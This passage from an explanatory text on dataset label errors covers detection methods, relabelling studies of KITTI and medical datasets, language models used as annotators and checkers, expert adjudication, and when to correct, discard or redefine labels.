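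Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds the errors exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, as when annotators confuse leopards with jaguars at the same rate in every photograph. Systematic errors break this condition. The model learns their pattern, so its prediction matches the wrong label and the method counts that label as correct, as in the audit of scanned pages. Holding examples back from training doesn't help, because the examples used for training contain the same mistake.

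*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the label errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with those that people recognised, and found that the two did not match.

### Missing labels in driving data

Confident learning checks existing labels, but the worst error in driving data is often a vehicle or pedestrian that no annotator marked. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system for finding such objects in LIDAR data, the point clouds that a laser scanner produces.

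Fixy runs a detection model over a short recording and links its detections from one moment to the next into tracks. It discards any track that overlaps a human label. Some of the remaining tracks are real objects that the labellers missed, and others are false detections. Fixy scores each track by comparing its size and speed with those of objects that people have already labelled. A truck-sized box scores highly if it keeps a steady volume and moves at a plausible speed, and poorly if its size changes from moment to moment. Experts then check the highest-scoring tracks.

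The researchers tried this on the ride-hailing company Lyft's public dataset, which a commercial supplier had labelled and checked. They found missing labels in 32 of 46 scenes. On average, 69 per cent of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39 per cent for earlier hand-written checks ranked by the model's confidence. On the researchers' own data, the figures were much closer, at 76 and 71 per cent.

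An exhaustive search of one 15-second scene found 24 unlabelled objects, of which Fixy had found 18. This 75 per cent is at best a rough guide, because it comes from a single scene. One of the objects Fixy found was a motorcycle close to the car and visible for less than a second, which both the supplier and an internal audit had missed. Fixy never lists an object that both the labellers and the detection model miss.

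#### Pedestrians in KITTI

Later work measured this blind spot on a larger scale. KITTI is a public collection of street images that researchers have used since 2012. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people search its images for pedestrians again and then vote on each one. They estimated that the original labels missed or misplaced between 18 and 49 per cent of pedestrians. The estimate depends on whether one counts small figures, doubtful ones and those in areas the original annotators deliberately skipped.

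They then tested how many of these errors automatic methods could find. Under fairly strict conditions there were 330 errors. One detector's suggestions included at most 186 of them, and another's included at most 260. With no minimum size, up to 66 per cent of the errors went undetected.

The correction method that took the least work introduced more errors than it removed. It asked 11 people whether each box contained a pedestrian, which took 38 seconds of work per box. With only 11 votes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who would say yes was 41 percentage points wide on average, so chance often decided the label of a doubtful box. The reference labels used about 48 answers and 125 seconds of work per box.

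#### How new labels changed the scores

In a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of KITTI's main classes and three other datasets. This increased the number of labelled objects in KITTI by 60 per cent. Experts examined a sample of the images and found that the original labels missed 41.5 per cent of the visible objects and the new labels missed 11.6 per cent. Most of the added objects were small or uncertain. Counting only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and had strong agreement between annotators reduced the number of missing objects from 22,710 to 961.

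The new labels changed the detectors' scores dramatically. The table shows average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall:

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

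The researchers suggest that the first three had adapted to KITTI's original labels. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, probably gained because many of the detections counted as false alarms were real objects. The researchers describe the ranking of models as largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first. A developer who needed to detect every visible road user would have rejected the best of the six models by using the original labels. The original ranking may still have been the better guide for a developer who cared only about large, nearby objects.

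The study also tested three specialised methods of finding label errors. All of them did worse than listing the detections that matched no label, in order of the detector's confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, the list contained 62 per cent of the label errors, and 57 per cent of its entries were real errors. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the figures were 44 and 28 per cent. Developers had mostly tested the specialised methods on artificial errors, which seem easier to find.

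### Language models as annotators and checkers

Large language models can now label a medical report or a street photograph for a fraction of a cent. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of filling in 14 fields from each of 2,923 reports on suspected blood clots in the lungs. A report's labels counted as accurate only if all 14 fields were right.

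| Method | Accurate reports | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 hours | €1,229.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 91.3% | Under a second | Not measured |
| Language model (average of 22) | 85.1% | 12.4 hours | €2.60 |
| Rules, with a language model for the failures | 98.5% | 1.8 hours | €0.40 |

The language models' accuracy varied widely around the average. A very small model got 54 per cent of reports right, while GPT-4.1-mini got 96 per cent, slightly more than the radiologists. The costs exclude the work of developing the rules and software.

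The 98.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the reference standard came partly from the rules being tested. Two radiologists corrected the fields that the rules had flagged as invalid and kept the rules' output for all the others. If the rules misread a field without flagging it, the mistake stayed in the reference standard. The combined method would then be marked correct for repeating it, and a radiologist who read the report correctly would be marked wrong. The comparison of costs is sound, but the study can't show that the combined method is more accurate than radiologists.

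Other medical results suggest that language models are accurate on average but weaker on unusual or doubtful cases. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a human research assistant extracted 98.4 per cent of the fields correctly from 49 ultrasound reports. The accuracy of the best of three locally run language models varied about three times as much from report to report as the assistant's, and was poor on a few. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted labels from reports on arm X-rays with 98.1 to 99.0 per cent accuracy, but identified only some of the cases that people had marked as uncertain.

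Highly accurate labels can still be inadequate when a condition is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom had a disease. If a language model finds all 1,000 but also labels 10 per cent of the healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic model measured against those labels appears to detect only 53 per cent of the cases. False positives are therefore the main concern when writing instructions for a language model that labels a rare finding.

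#### Checking boxes in street images

*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to check labels. A conventional detector first flags labels that differ from its own output. The vision-language model then checks whether each flagged label's bounding box contains the named object and fits it well.

The researchers added artificial errors to KITTI. Among the errors that reached the second stage, Gemini Flash 2.0 caught 96 per cent of wrong classes but only 65 per cent of badly placed boxes. DeepSeek-VL2 caught 99 per cent of missing labels but only 1 per cent of badly placed boxes. Training a small model, Llama, on examples of such errors raised its detection of badly placed boxes from 14 to 90 per cent. The general-purpose models in this test are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better without such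 training.

The system also found 39 genuine errors in KITTI's original labels. The experiment assumed that KITTI was otherwise nearly clean, but the relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues contradicts this. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been real errors, and the small model may have learned from its training examples to accept other errors.

#### Errors shared with the trained model

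When a language model writes the labels, its mistakes tend to follow patterns in the wording of a report or the appearance of an image. A model trained on those labels can learn the same patterns, and a test set labelled by the same language model won't reveal the problem. Chavoshi and colleagues did not cover this danger in their repeated trials, because they generated the labelling errors independently of the diagnostic model's errors.

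A second language model is useful as a check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Yang and colleagues point out that language models may share training data, instructions and preferences, such as favouring the longer of two answers. A team should count how often the two models make the same mistake on examples with a trusted answer before relying on their agreement.

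### Adjudication by experts

In adjudication, someone with more expertise or more time decides the disputed cases. Experts are scarce, so teams usually choose which cases to send them using methods that need less expert time.

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had GPT-5.4 read 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public set of chest scans, and label 18 kinds of abnormality. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. Radiologists then reviewed a sample of the disagreements. Excluding swollen lymph nodes, which the team reviewed separately, the radiologists agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases and with the existing label in 25. Accepting every change GPT-5.4 proposed would have improved the labels overall, but made about one correct label wrong for every three errors it corrected.

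Reviewing only disagreements misses cases where both sources give the same wrong label, so the team also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the original labels on these, and a majority vote of three language models did better still. But the radiologists worked from the written reports, so if the original reader had overlooked a tumour on the scan, it would be missing from every set of labels.

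#### A benchmark whose answers were wrong

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the notes and ordinary programs to calculate the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 test answers. They had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each score five times without access to the existing answer, and accepted a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27 per cent of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

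Physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed scores themselves. Their answers matched the recalculated labels in 74 per cent of cases and the original labels in 20 per cent. Because these cases had the worst disagreements, the 20 per cent figure is not an estimate of the benchmark's overall accuracy. Only one physician decided each case, so that physician's mistakes would go undetected.

Replacing the labels raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Some of that rise may come from tendencies those models share with Gemini, since physicians had not checked most of the new labels. The training experiment is more convincing. Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original labels and another on the recalculated ones, keeping everything else the same. On cases that physicians had labelled, the second model scored 13.5 points higher, which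 shows that the errors GPT-4 had introduced into the original labels made the first model worse.

Ye and colleagues hid the existing answers from the physicians because a suggested answer can influence a reviewer. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by showing annotators some objects with a suggested class and some without. For kitchen items, the suggestion raised the share of annotators who chose that class by about 17 percentage points. They found no such effect in KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart.

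### Comparison with an independent measurement

Experts who read the same scan or photograph as the annotator can be misled by the same shadow. An independent measurement uses evidence other than that image. A biopsy examines tissue from a suspicious lump directly. In a teardown inspection, engineers take apart a removed pump and look at the seal. For a street scene, radar can show that there is a solid object in a patch of glare.

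A measurement used to check a label must be independent of the label's likely errors and describe the same moment as the label. A seal may tear while a technician removes it, and a biopsy needle may miss the diseased part of a lump. Doctors also take biopsies mainly from patients who already look ill, so the results show how many positive labels are false but give little information about missed disease.

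Annotators who draw a three-dimensional box around a partly hidden car have to guess how far it extends. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) checks their labels against the car's factory dimensions, which a vision-language model works out from its picture. These dimensions are independent of how much of the car the laser scanner reached. Where they differed sharply from the human label, the label was sometimes wrong. However, if the model misidentifies the car, the dimensions will be precise but wrong.

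Two independent sources can provide an estimate of how many objects both have missed. Suppose annotators working from camera images find 90 pedestrians, radar finds 80, and 72 appear in both lists. The annotators found 72 of radar's 80, or 90 per cent. If they found the same share of all pedestrians, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 98, so about two are missing from both. This estimate is too low if the same pedestrians are hard for both sources to detect, such as children behind parked cars, because the lists then overlap more than independent ones would.

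### When to correct, discard, keep or redefine

When a team finds a doubtful label, it should determine what the doubt is about. It can show experts the example, along with the best evidence available, and ask whether they disagree about what is there or about what to call it.

If the evidence shows what the label should be under the existing definition, the team should correct it, record the change and look for other errors with the same cause. The team should not change a label only because a model flagged it, as the cheap corrections to KITTI and the radiologists' 25 rejections show. Correction also doesn't help if the label is a proxy, because relabelling to the same definition only records the wrong quantity more accurately.

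Discarding an example makes sense when it has no right answer, such as a MedCalc-Bench question about a score that depends on a test the patient never had. It is risky when the answer exists but is hard to determine. If most of the doubtful touchdowns happened in heavy rain, deleting them leaves few rainy touchdowns for the model to learn from and few in the test set to reveal the problem. The procedure of Northcutt and colleagues removes suspect examples and then gives the remaining ones more weight to keep the classes in balance, which restores the total weight of touchdowns but not the share that happened in rain.

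When the evidence is inconclusive and the team can't get more, it can keep the disagreement as a soft label, which records a probability instead of a single answer. If six in ten annotators see a pedestrian, the label is 0.6, and the ideal model also outputs 0.6. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) collected at least 11 opinions on each object and compared the results with experts' judgements. In the KITTI dataset, the soft labels averaged 0.74 for objects that experts considered clear, 0.42 for doubtful ones and 0.25 for wrong ones. Their first attempts at training on such labels brought only small improvements.

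A soft label measures how divided annotators are, not how likely they are to be right. If nine of 11 annotators overlook a person in dark clothing, the label is 0.18 even though the person is there. An emergency braking system would need a low threshold, or better evidence about such cases, to avoid learning to ignore them.

If experts agree on what they see but not on what to call it, the definition needs to change. In CT-RATE, the label for swollen lymph nodes matched GPT-5.4's only 79.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.31, far below every other category. Some of the original positive labels came from reports that mentioned only small nodes, with no sign of disease. The radiologists supported GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disputed cases, but Yamagishi and colleagues also recommend clearer criteria for when a node counts as abnormal. Similarly, some of the differences between factory dimensions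 and the labels in a public driving dataset may arise because the labels include wing mirrors and antennas. Both measurements can be correct, but the larger one is needed to judge whether a car can fit through a gap.

A new definition also means relabelling the old examples, including the test set, and retesting the previous model, because its old score measures performance under the old definition.
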